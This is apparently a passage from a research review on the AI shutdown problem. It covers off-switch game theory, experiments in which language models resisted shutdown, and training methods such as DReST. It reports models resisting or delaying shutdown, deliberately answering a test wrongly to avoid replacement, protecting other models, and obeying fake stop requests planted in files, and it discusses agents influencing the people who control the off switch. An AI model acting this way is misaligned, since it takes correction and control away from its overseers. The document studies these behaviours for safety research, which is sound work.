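where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's decisions track U. The second is what the robot would lose if overrides were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

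Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it useless at choosing actions. Designers also have to consider whether the robot has other sources of information. In the basic game, it learns only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if it had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Neth also distinguishes learning Alice's answer from deferring to it. Learning it does no harm if Rob can ignore it, but deferring means accepting it, and at an error rate of 2%, Rob would do best to book regardless of what she says. Rob's starting beliefs therefore matter a great deal, and Neth argues that they may be as hard to specify correctly as the reward function, whose errors the game was meant to make harmless. Some agents may also avoid the information because it could be misleading, including those that give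 extra weight to worst cases and those that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly.

Even with a perfectly rational human, an agent may have good reason to bypass the switch if it knows something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff to both from running the code is:

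| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only when the code is modern, which gives an average of 1.75. This plan takes away the human's chance to stop the assistant from running legacy code, but the human does better on average than if the assistant always waited. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less under the best plan.

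### What decides whether the agent interferes

For an agent that maximises expected value, most of these assumptions fit into one condition. After a request to shut down, the agent interferes if

$$(g-f)\big(\mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{request}]-r_{\text{off}}\big) > c$$

where c is the full cost of interfering, including any aversion to doing it. The theorems about recurrent states help to explain why W might be large. They give no information about how far the agent can lower the chance of shutdown, what that would cost, or how a request changes W.

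If the patrol robot's reward counts only corners, W stays at 100 however urgent the owner's reasons are. A request can lower W only if the agent has something to learn from it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) says an agent holds its goal as "settled" if it sees no value in human correction, either as evidence about the goal or as a remedy for its own mistakes. An agent that is sure of its goal but unsure of its competence can therefore still see value in an override, but only if it thinks people usually intervene for good reasons.

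Designers could instead change the agent's values so that it gains from deferring. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting alone and asking a human. Because of how its rewards are set up, it learns to ask when the risk is high, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's preferences to do so. Like training an aversion to tampering, this approach depends on whether the rewards cover the situations that matter.

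Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal of promoting human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could still want to reduce the chance that anyone overrides it. It could do this without harming anyone or touching the shutdown button, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people who can press the button. Such an agent might still shut down every time someone pressed it, so testing only whether it complies would not detect the problem.

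## Do experiments with language models show the same incentive?

Several research groups have tested whether language models let people stop them. In most of these tests the model has a task to finish, which gives it a reason to keep running even if the reward for finishing comes only once. This makes the results hard to interpret as evidence about recurrent states.

### Shutdown before the work is done

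*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, reports the best-known experiment. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message announced that the next request would switch the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

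The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction". *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models they would never run again modestly raised resistance in those that already resisted.

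Thorstad finds the high initial rates of resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that this was a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. That last point holds only for the runs with an instruction to comply, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 without one.

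### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), built a similar environment after Palisade's first report and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

| What the prompt told the model | When the shutdown came | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | During the task | 7% |
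| Shutdown might come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | During the task | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown | After the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the model did not necessarily resist shutdown in the 93% of runs outside the 7%. Palisade counted only successful resistance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Full compliance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

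Whenever the model failed to comply in the second condition, it wrote that it needed to finish the task, or at least not lose its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might well think the announcement is part of the puzzle.

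Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought this environment was too noisy to detect one.

One of the Palisade researchers replied online that the two teams mostly agree, since Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive and also attributes the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks. The teams still disagree about how reliably instructions that give shutdown priority remove the resistance. Such instructions had not removed it in every model Palisade tested. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their own environment, those wordings worked less well than their own. The Palisade researcher also argued that someone who searches hard enough will find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how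 much searching each team had to do. Palisade had found the resistance in about the second set-up it tried.

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one of the investigators distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish a task from a general tendency towards self-preservation learned in training. The investigator worried much less about the task-driven kind, because users can add an instruction that puts shutdown first. Another participant thought the task-driven kind was enough to cause trouble, because if staying on helps with almost any goal, a model can infer this in every session without having a lasting goal of its own. Their disagreement is about whether people will be able to set a capable model's goals and limits reliably in plain language.

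### Separating an unfinished task from repeated reward

If finishing the list of problems is worth 1 to a model and stopping early is worth nothing, then continuing is worth at most 1 before the model submits its answers and 0 afterwards, whatever the discount factor γ. The patrol robot's route is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 from every corner, no matter how many laps the robot has done. An agent with an unfinished task should therefore lose its reason to resist shutdown once it finishes, while an agent with renewable reward should keep it.

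The last row of the table fits the unfinished-task explanation, but it isn't evidence against the repeated-reward explanation. The models couldn't earn any more reward in that environment after they submitted their answers, so an agent that avoided shutdown only to keep collecting reward would have complied too.

A test that separates the explanations would deliver the shutdown request after the task is complete, and vary how much the model could still earn. The predictions differ:

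| Still available after the task | Unfinished task explains resistance | Repeated reward explains it | A drive to survive explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| 10 optional points, one at a time | Complies | Resists a little | Resists |
| 1,000 optional points, one at a time | Complies | Resists strongly | Resists about as much as before |

The optional points would have to come from something that never ends, such as each further minute that a service stays online. Otherwise, the model would just have a new task to finish. Another condition could offer a single later prize of 1,000 points. Since rewards add up in the theory, an undiscounted agent should resist shutdown as strongly for the prize as for the stream of points.

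Points in a prompt differ from reward in training. To find out whether training itself creates the incentive, researchers would have to train some models on tasks with renewable reward and others on tasks with one final reward, then give both groups the same shutdown request.

None of the experiments in this section varied whether a model could collect reward repeatedly. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes a prompt with no unfinished task, in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 points and is shut down for a period if it chooses 3. The prompt sets the length of the shutdown on a scale from 0 to 10. But the model collects its points only once, so a longer shutdown does not reduce its reward.

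### How language-model training differs from the theorems

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains that when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is usually the prompt plus all the text so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Because the text only grows, the model cannot return to an earlier state within a run.

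If the state includes the full transcript and the transcript only grows, no state can recur. No state can then have a discounted visit count above 1, so the theorem of Krakovna and Kramar, which needs at least one such state, gives no guarantee. A server that the model manages may go down and come back up, but the longer transcript makes the full state new, just as battery wear puts the robot in a new state on every lap. Some systems replace a long history with a short summary or erase intermediate steps, which could in principle bring back an earlier state.

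The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, and γ is usually 1, so extra text doesn't increase the reward unless it improves the result. A lower γ would favour stopping sooner. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 has a discounted value of about 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token answer and 0.14 at the start of a 2,000-token one.

Many developers also penalise length directly. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan the synthesis of a chemical. The model gets a reward of 1 for a complete route, minus 0.02 for each search call above 20, up to a total deduction of 0.3. Long routes get a similar penalty. The model gets −1 if it ends without a complete route, and −1.5 if it never makes a valid tool call. If training counted an interruption as a failed run, the model would have a reason to avoid interruption only until it completed the route.

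A language model also learns to stop during training, because it ends each answer with an end-of-sequence token. But it produces this token itself, normally when the answer is finished, and the user can write again afterwards. This does little to prepare it for stopping in the middle of a task when someone else asks.

The theorem also leaves out the common penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the penalty is β times the usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that resisting shutdown earns Δ more reward than complying. The best policy under this penalty satisfies

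$$\frac{P(\text{resist})}{P(\text{comply})} = \frac{P_0(\text{resist})}{P_0(\text{comply})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ gives the original model's probabilities. If the original model resists once in 1,000 runs and Δ is 1, the trained model resists in 0.27% of runs at β = 1 and in about 96% at β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore preserve a habit of complying, but only if it is strong compared with what resistance would earn. A single final reward limits Δ, whereas a reward that renewed itself for ever could make Δ large enough to outweigh any fixed β.

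Longer tasks can bring back some of the biases of older reinforcement learning. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a model on profit in a business simulation, where a run that ends in an error scores −$65,000. One method judged each run against others from the same starting point, so a single failed run made the rest score well by comparison, even those that had earned over $3,000 less than a reference run. The paper gives this as a plausible reason why long outputs close to the time limit became more common. Rewarding a run only if it beat the reference avoided the problem. The large penalty for ending in an error worked much like an alive bonus, although no recurrent state was involved.

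Training can also change what models say about shutdown even when there is no loop to reward them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models trained more on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

### Unfinished work in newer tests

Biyani and colleagues, whose shutdown requests in the middle of software tasks met with little resistance, also classified the reasons that models gave when they did not stop. The table shows the main ones, as shares of the non-compliant responses:

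| Stated reason | Software repair | Command-line tasks | Sessions with real developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Unfinished work accounts for about a quarter to a third of the responses. In all three settings, models also complied most reliably when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task, which left the models nothing to finish.

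The timing of the requests gives mixed evidence. On software repair tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests in the first tenth of the conversation to 1.2% for those in the last tenth. This rise fits a drive to complete the task better than an incentive to preserve future rewards, since fewer rewards remain near the end. On command-line tasks, however, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because models expressed suspicion about late requests less often.

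The models could check a digital signature on each stop request, which matters because they may suspect that a request is fake. On command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance was 0% with signatures and 23.0% without them, and Qwen 3.8 27B's was 11.7% with signatures and 47.5% without them. Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible, since it may not be genuine. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

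In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly what leads models to break rules. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In some tasks, the shortcut kept a machine or a training run going past its scheduled end. Models took shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6% when the official procedure could not succeed. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making the shortcut useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Adding an existential threat to an already critical task lowered it by only 0.5 points. These models broke rules mainly when doing so helped them complete the task.

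### When the model's own future is at stake

*SurvAIval* gives more support to the idea that some models respond to what will happen to them. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up computing power or report its own fault, and then stays silent. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models and found self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those self-preservation runs, the step the person needed never happened.

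This rate is far higher than the rates in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, but the tests measure different things. An agent in *SurvAIval* makes the decision itself, usually under several pressures at once, and even hesitating before complying counts as self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 64% in *SurvAIval* and about 1% when it received a signed request to stop.

In the core scenarios, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the needed step from 24% to 12%. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all runs, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When someone else could do the work, citations of the task fell to about 6%, and citations of the agent's own fate did not change. The two motives therefore seem at least partly separate.

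In another comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. They gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Trying to avoid leaving the test unfinished does not explain this difference well, because the agents finish the test either way.

Repeated reward could explain both results, since a restricted agent can still achieve some things and a deleted agent can achieve nothing more. But a model playing a character who fears death would behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues varied how severe and permanent the loss was, not how much reward remained, so their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

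Other results have little to do with the agent's own future. A coding agent that was supposed to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Protecting another model would not obviously increase an agent's own reward. The researchers suggest that models may have learned patterns of human concern for others from their training data.

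*SurvAIval* also bears on the difference between declining and resisting. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it showed self-preservation in 30% of runs, usually by agreeing and then putting the step off, and it blocked the step in 82% of those cases. When the step would happen unless the agent intervened, self-preservation was slightly more common, at 35% of runs, but the agent blocked the step in fewer than half of those cases. Most agents that objected did so openly and let the step go ahead. A shutdown that needs no action from the agent is therefore safer than one that relies on its cooperation.

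### What tests of current models measure

Newer models often show less self-preservation, but not always. In *SurvAIval*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also among the lowest, and when it or GPT-6.1 Sol did resist, neither acted covertly or intervened to stop the step. But Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. In 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues count as delay but accept can be reasonable.

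The 15 models that Biyani and colleagues tested did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The most closely related models they tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, failed to comply with signed requests in at most 0.3% of responses in every setting. The tests measured only whether a model complied with a request, not whether it tried to prevent one.

The developers' safety reports add evidence on other risks. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Neither finding measures how often the newest models comply with shutdown.

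## Can training remove the incentive to keep running?

An agent that maximises reward keeps running whenever continuing is worth more to it than shutting down. Designers can raise the value of shutdown, lower the value of future reward, or stop interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. A newer proposal is to train the agent to have no preference between short and long runs.

### Paying the agent to shut down

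Suppose the patrol robot gets a reward of 1 at every corner and OFF gives its reward only once. The route is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the robot should stop only if OFF gives more than 10 at γ = 0.9, or more than 100 at γ = 0.99. In other environments, Krakovna and Kramar's inequality sets a similar minimum, which also depends on how often the agent could revisit rewarding states. The designer therefore has to know how much reward the agent could get by continuing. A reward of 150 is enough for this robot at γ = 0.99, but not if it moves to a building where every corner gives 2, because the route there is worth 200.

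A reward above the threshold makes the robot useless, because it then stops at START and never patrols. Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", in which a correction term keeps the value of shutting down equal to the value of continuing to run as the agent's prospects change. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) object that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no incentive to keep its off switch working.

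Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would block it from shutting down until it had done some useful work. The robot's owner could lock the off switch away and unlock it after 20 laps. During training, the agent would come across a shutdown button and get a large reward for each press.

They argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. For example, it could mean that the agent's use of computing power falls below a threshold. The agent also has less reason to take endless precautions. An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep checking and making more, but an agent that has shut down does nothing further. The goal can also act as a tripwire. If the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, an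 AI that learns to hack should open the safe and switch itself off instead of using that skill against people.

The main objection to rewarding shutdown is that the agent may provoke people into shutting it down. Suppose the robot's only reward is 100 for shutdown, and γ = 0.99. If it patrols for twenty laps to get shut down, which takes 80 steps, the reward is worth about 45 at the start. If it could alarm its owner into pressing the switch within 5 steps, the reward would be worth about 95.

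Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. They would quickly cut the agent's computing power until it could do almost nothing, then wait before switching it off. In the example, misbehaviour stops being worthwhile once the delay exceeds 75 steps. They also point out that the agent ends up switched off, so the designers can correct the set-up and try again. Another option is to use shutdown-seeking agents only to test a development process, and then give deployed systems other goals. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that those systems would have no tripwire.

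Thornley and colleagues raise the worse possibility that the agent might try to ensure that nobody can ever turn it back on, and do serious harm in the process. Training could also produce a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent may come to value the button itself, and disable the button's shutdown function so that it can press the button and keep running. If each press still gave a reward, the agent could repeat this in a rewarding loop.

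### Making the agent less patient

Lowering γ reduces the value of continuing without changing any reward, so a much smaller reward for OFF is enough to make the robot stop. But a lower γ doesn't reverse the preference by itself. If OFF gives the same reward of 1 as each corner, the route is worth more than OFF at any γ above 0.

A less patient robot is also less willing to give up reward now for more later. Suppose that ten steps of maintenance, during which it earns nothing, would permanently double its reward from 1 to 2 per step. At γ = 0.99, maintenance raises the value of the robot's future from 100 to 181. At γ = 0.9, it lowers the value from 10 to 7, so the robot should never do it. The break-even point is γ ≈ 0.933. This is a drawback of making an agent too impatient to give up much reward for influence over its shutdown button, an option that Thornley considers.

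David Dalrymple proposed a "shutdown timer", which gives the agent a goal that covers only a fixed period, after which it prefers to stop. Thornley and colleagues think this would help, but they also think there may be no period that is both long enough to preserve the agent's abilities and short enough to be safe.

### Keeping interruptions out of the learning process

If people often interrupt an agent during training, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Safely interruptible agents* (2016). In their scheme, as Thornley and colleagues describe it, an interruption policy takes control of the agent, and the agent trains with an algorithm that the interruptions don't bias. Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA, a similar algorithm, both meet this requirement.

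Both algorithms learn a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move their estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new state. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it. SARSA uses the action $a'$ that comes next, which may be the interruption.

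Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors. In the middle of the first, a supervisor takes control half the time. The robot's best action there is worth 10 and the supervisor's is worth 2. In the second corridor nobody interferes, and the best action is worth 8. Q-learning assigns the middle of the first corridor a value of 10, so the robot keeps using that corridor. SARSA assigns it 6 on average, so the robot learns to avoid the supervisor by taking the second. The bias disappears if SARSA's update uses the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the supervisor's.

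This works only if the algorithm treats an interruption as a replaced action. If the supervisor's intervention counted as a transition to OFF, Q-learning would learn that the first corridor often leads there.

Policy-gradient methods don't qualify, because they make actions more likely when high rewards follow. An interruption that lowers the reward therefore makes the actions before it less likely. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 test by Jan Leike and others. In a small grid world, an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it.

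This is a serious limitation, because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. Even with a suitable algorithm, the method ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that the agent might still generalise badly and resist shutdown in deployment. The method also leaves the value of continuing unchanged, so the patrol robot would still choose "go" over "stop". Gunter and colleagues observe that the treatment of interruptions matters during training, but only the finished policy matters in deployment.

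### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley's theorem that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent to its shutdown button assumes that the agent has complete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents with a particular kind of incomplete preferences, called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a whole run, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers better runs to worse ones of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good one of them is.

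"Preference" refers only to behaviour here. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown even half the time, because an agent in the real world rarely chooses a run length outright. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, and resisting only changes the odds. An agent that doesn't care which length it gets has no reason to spend resources changing those odds, just as someone happy to settle a question by flipping a coin has no reason to pay to bias the coin. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares this agent to one that maximises expected value but is certain that it can't affect its chance of shutdown at each step.

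One of the test questions in the latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates the difference. A language model has to summarise a legal case, and can spend some of its time on a script that makes early shutdown less likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
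| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A model that maximises its average score should write the script, but one that compares only runs of the same length should not, because writing it would lower the score by two points whether shutdown came early or late.

The argument requires that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. If it has none, the agent has no preference between resisting and not resisting, so it might resist. Thornley and colleagues expect resistance to have some downside in almost every case, since it takes resources, but they call the argument from POST to allowing shutdown "somewhat speculative".

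### How the DReST reward works

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST. The agent plays the same grid world many times in a row. Each play is a "mini-episode", and the whole series is a "meta-episode". The grid contains coins and a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. In mini-episode number $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives a reward of

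$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $a$ is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which it chose that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The experiments used λ = 0.9.

Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of a longer run. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, collecting it gives a reward of 1 in both cases. The power of λ reduces the reward for a length that the agent has chosen too often. After ten long runs in a row, the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.59, and the reward for a short run by 1.69.

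An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between short and long runs. Training prevents this by making all the mini-episodes look the same to the agent, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over 32 mini-episodes, an agent that always makes the best possible long run collects a total reward of about 15.9, while one that chooses evenly between the best short run and the best long run collects about 32.7 on average.

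Thornley and colleagues measure the result with two quantities. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability that a run has length $l$. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

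$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_{l} p_l\,\frac{C_l}{C_l^{*}}$$

where $C_l$ is the average discounted value of the coins that the agent collects in runs of length $l$, and $C_l^{*}$ is the highest average that any policy could reach in runs of that length. An agent that chooses evenly, takes the best coin in short runs and gets half the possible value in long ones has a usefulness of 0.75.

Thornley and colleagues prove that if a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximizes expected DReST return also maximizes neutrality and usefulness.

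### Results in grid worlds

The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, with a table of action probabilities instead of a neural network. In the main grid, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, scoring 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, scoring 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

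In real tasks, designers may not know the most an agent could achieve in a run of each length, so the researchers tried leaving out the division by $m$. They used a grid where one run length gave a coin worth 1 and the other gave a coin whose value varied from 0.1 to 10. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough.

DReST can't use standard Q-learning, which doesn't learn random policies, so it relies on policy-gradient methods. Safe interruptibility excludes those methods, which makes the two approaches hard to combine.

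Cullen and colleagues then tested whether neural networks trained with DReST behave the same way in grids they have never seen. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, and no test grid was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. These are the test results after 100 million steps, averaged over five training runs:

| Training algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
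|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on the test grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random made the DReST agents less likely to overfit, that is, to learn details of the training grids that don't carry over to new ones.

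### Results with language models

An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported near-perfect results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result at each of two shutdown times. The models then answered 500 prompts about new kinds of task. Neutrality rose from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama, and both scored 1.000 for usefulness after training.

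The researchers also gave the models questions like the one about the legal summary, where delaying shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score at each run length. Training had not included such choices, but Qwen's average probability of choosing to delay shutdown still fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. In control questions, Qwen still favoured changing the odds of shutdown when doing so improved the score at each run length. Llama became reluctant even then, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the benefit.

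In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* announced that option-order effects explained part of the earlier language-model results. In other words, the models' choices had depended partly on where an option stood in the list. The researchers repeated the experiments with four other models, three of them larger, put the options in random order and let the models reason before answering. They also added a better baseline, the same models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward based on the task score. Neutrality on new kinds of task was:

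| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case. An agent that chose one of two lengths five times in six would have a neutrality of 0.65, so the models were far from indifferent to run length before DReST and still showed some bias after it. Thornley and colleagues argue that approximate neutrality may be enough, because someone who chooses to flip a biased coin has no reason to pay to bias it further.

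DReST had a smaller effect on whether models paid to change the odds of shutdown. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the share of answers in which they did by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where changing the odds brought little benefit. DReST therefore made the models less willing to pay for a longer run, but did not reliably remove that willingness when the gain was larger.

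These models chose between written options and faced no actual threat of shutdown. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers and carry out longer tasks, and to check whether POST is easier to instil than good values. They expect it to be, because a run's length is easy to observe and the rule is simple. If POST were just as hard to instil, it would be a poor safeguard against an agent that had learned the wrong goals.

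### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that an agent trained in this way gives up performance. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An agent that always chooses the long run collects two coins, while a neutral agent, which chooses each run half the time, collects 1.5 on average. Both have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average, 49.5 fewer than the other agent, and this loss grows without limit as the long run's yield increases.

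Thorstad compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. On this argument, you shouldn't pay because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument is bad because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can at each run length but ignores its ability to make the run longer. Thorstad calls the resulting loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

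Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that maximised the number of coins would have to prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown. They have not yet tested how well neutral agents perform by the ordinary standard.

The neutral agent should give up less reward when it can't choose how long it runs. If the owner decides that the run will be long, the agent collects both coins. It can still plan ahead. A patrol robot that treats its chance of shutdown as fixed and low should do the ten steps of maintenance, which a robot with γ = 0.9 would skip.

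Some loss remains whenever the agent could give something up to run longer. In the question about the legal summary, the neutral choice lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.1. This loss is unavoidable because the agent is turning down the same kind of trade that would lead another agent to resist shutdown.

Neutrality can also make an agent careless about provoking its own shutdown. Suppose the patrol robot could earn one extra point by blocking a fire exit, but this would raise the chance that its owner switches it off at the next step from 1% to 99%. For any given run length, the robot would score one point more by blocking the exit, so we should expect it to do so. It wouldn't give up points to stop the owner from switching it off afterwards, but the owner would have to notice the problem and train it to care about fire exits.
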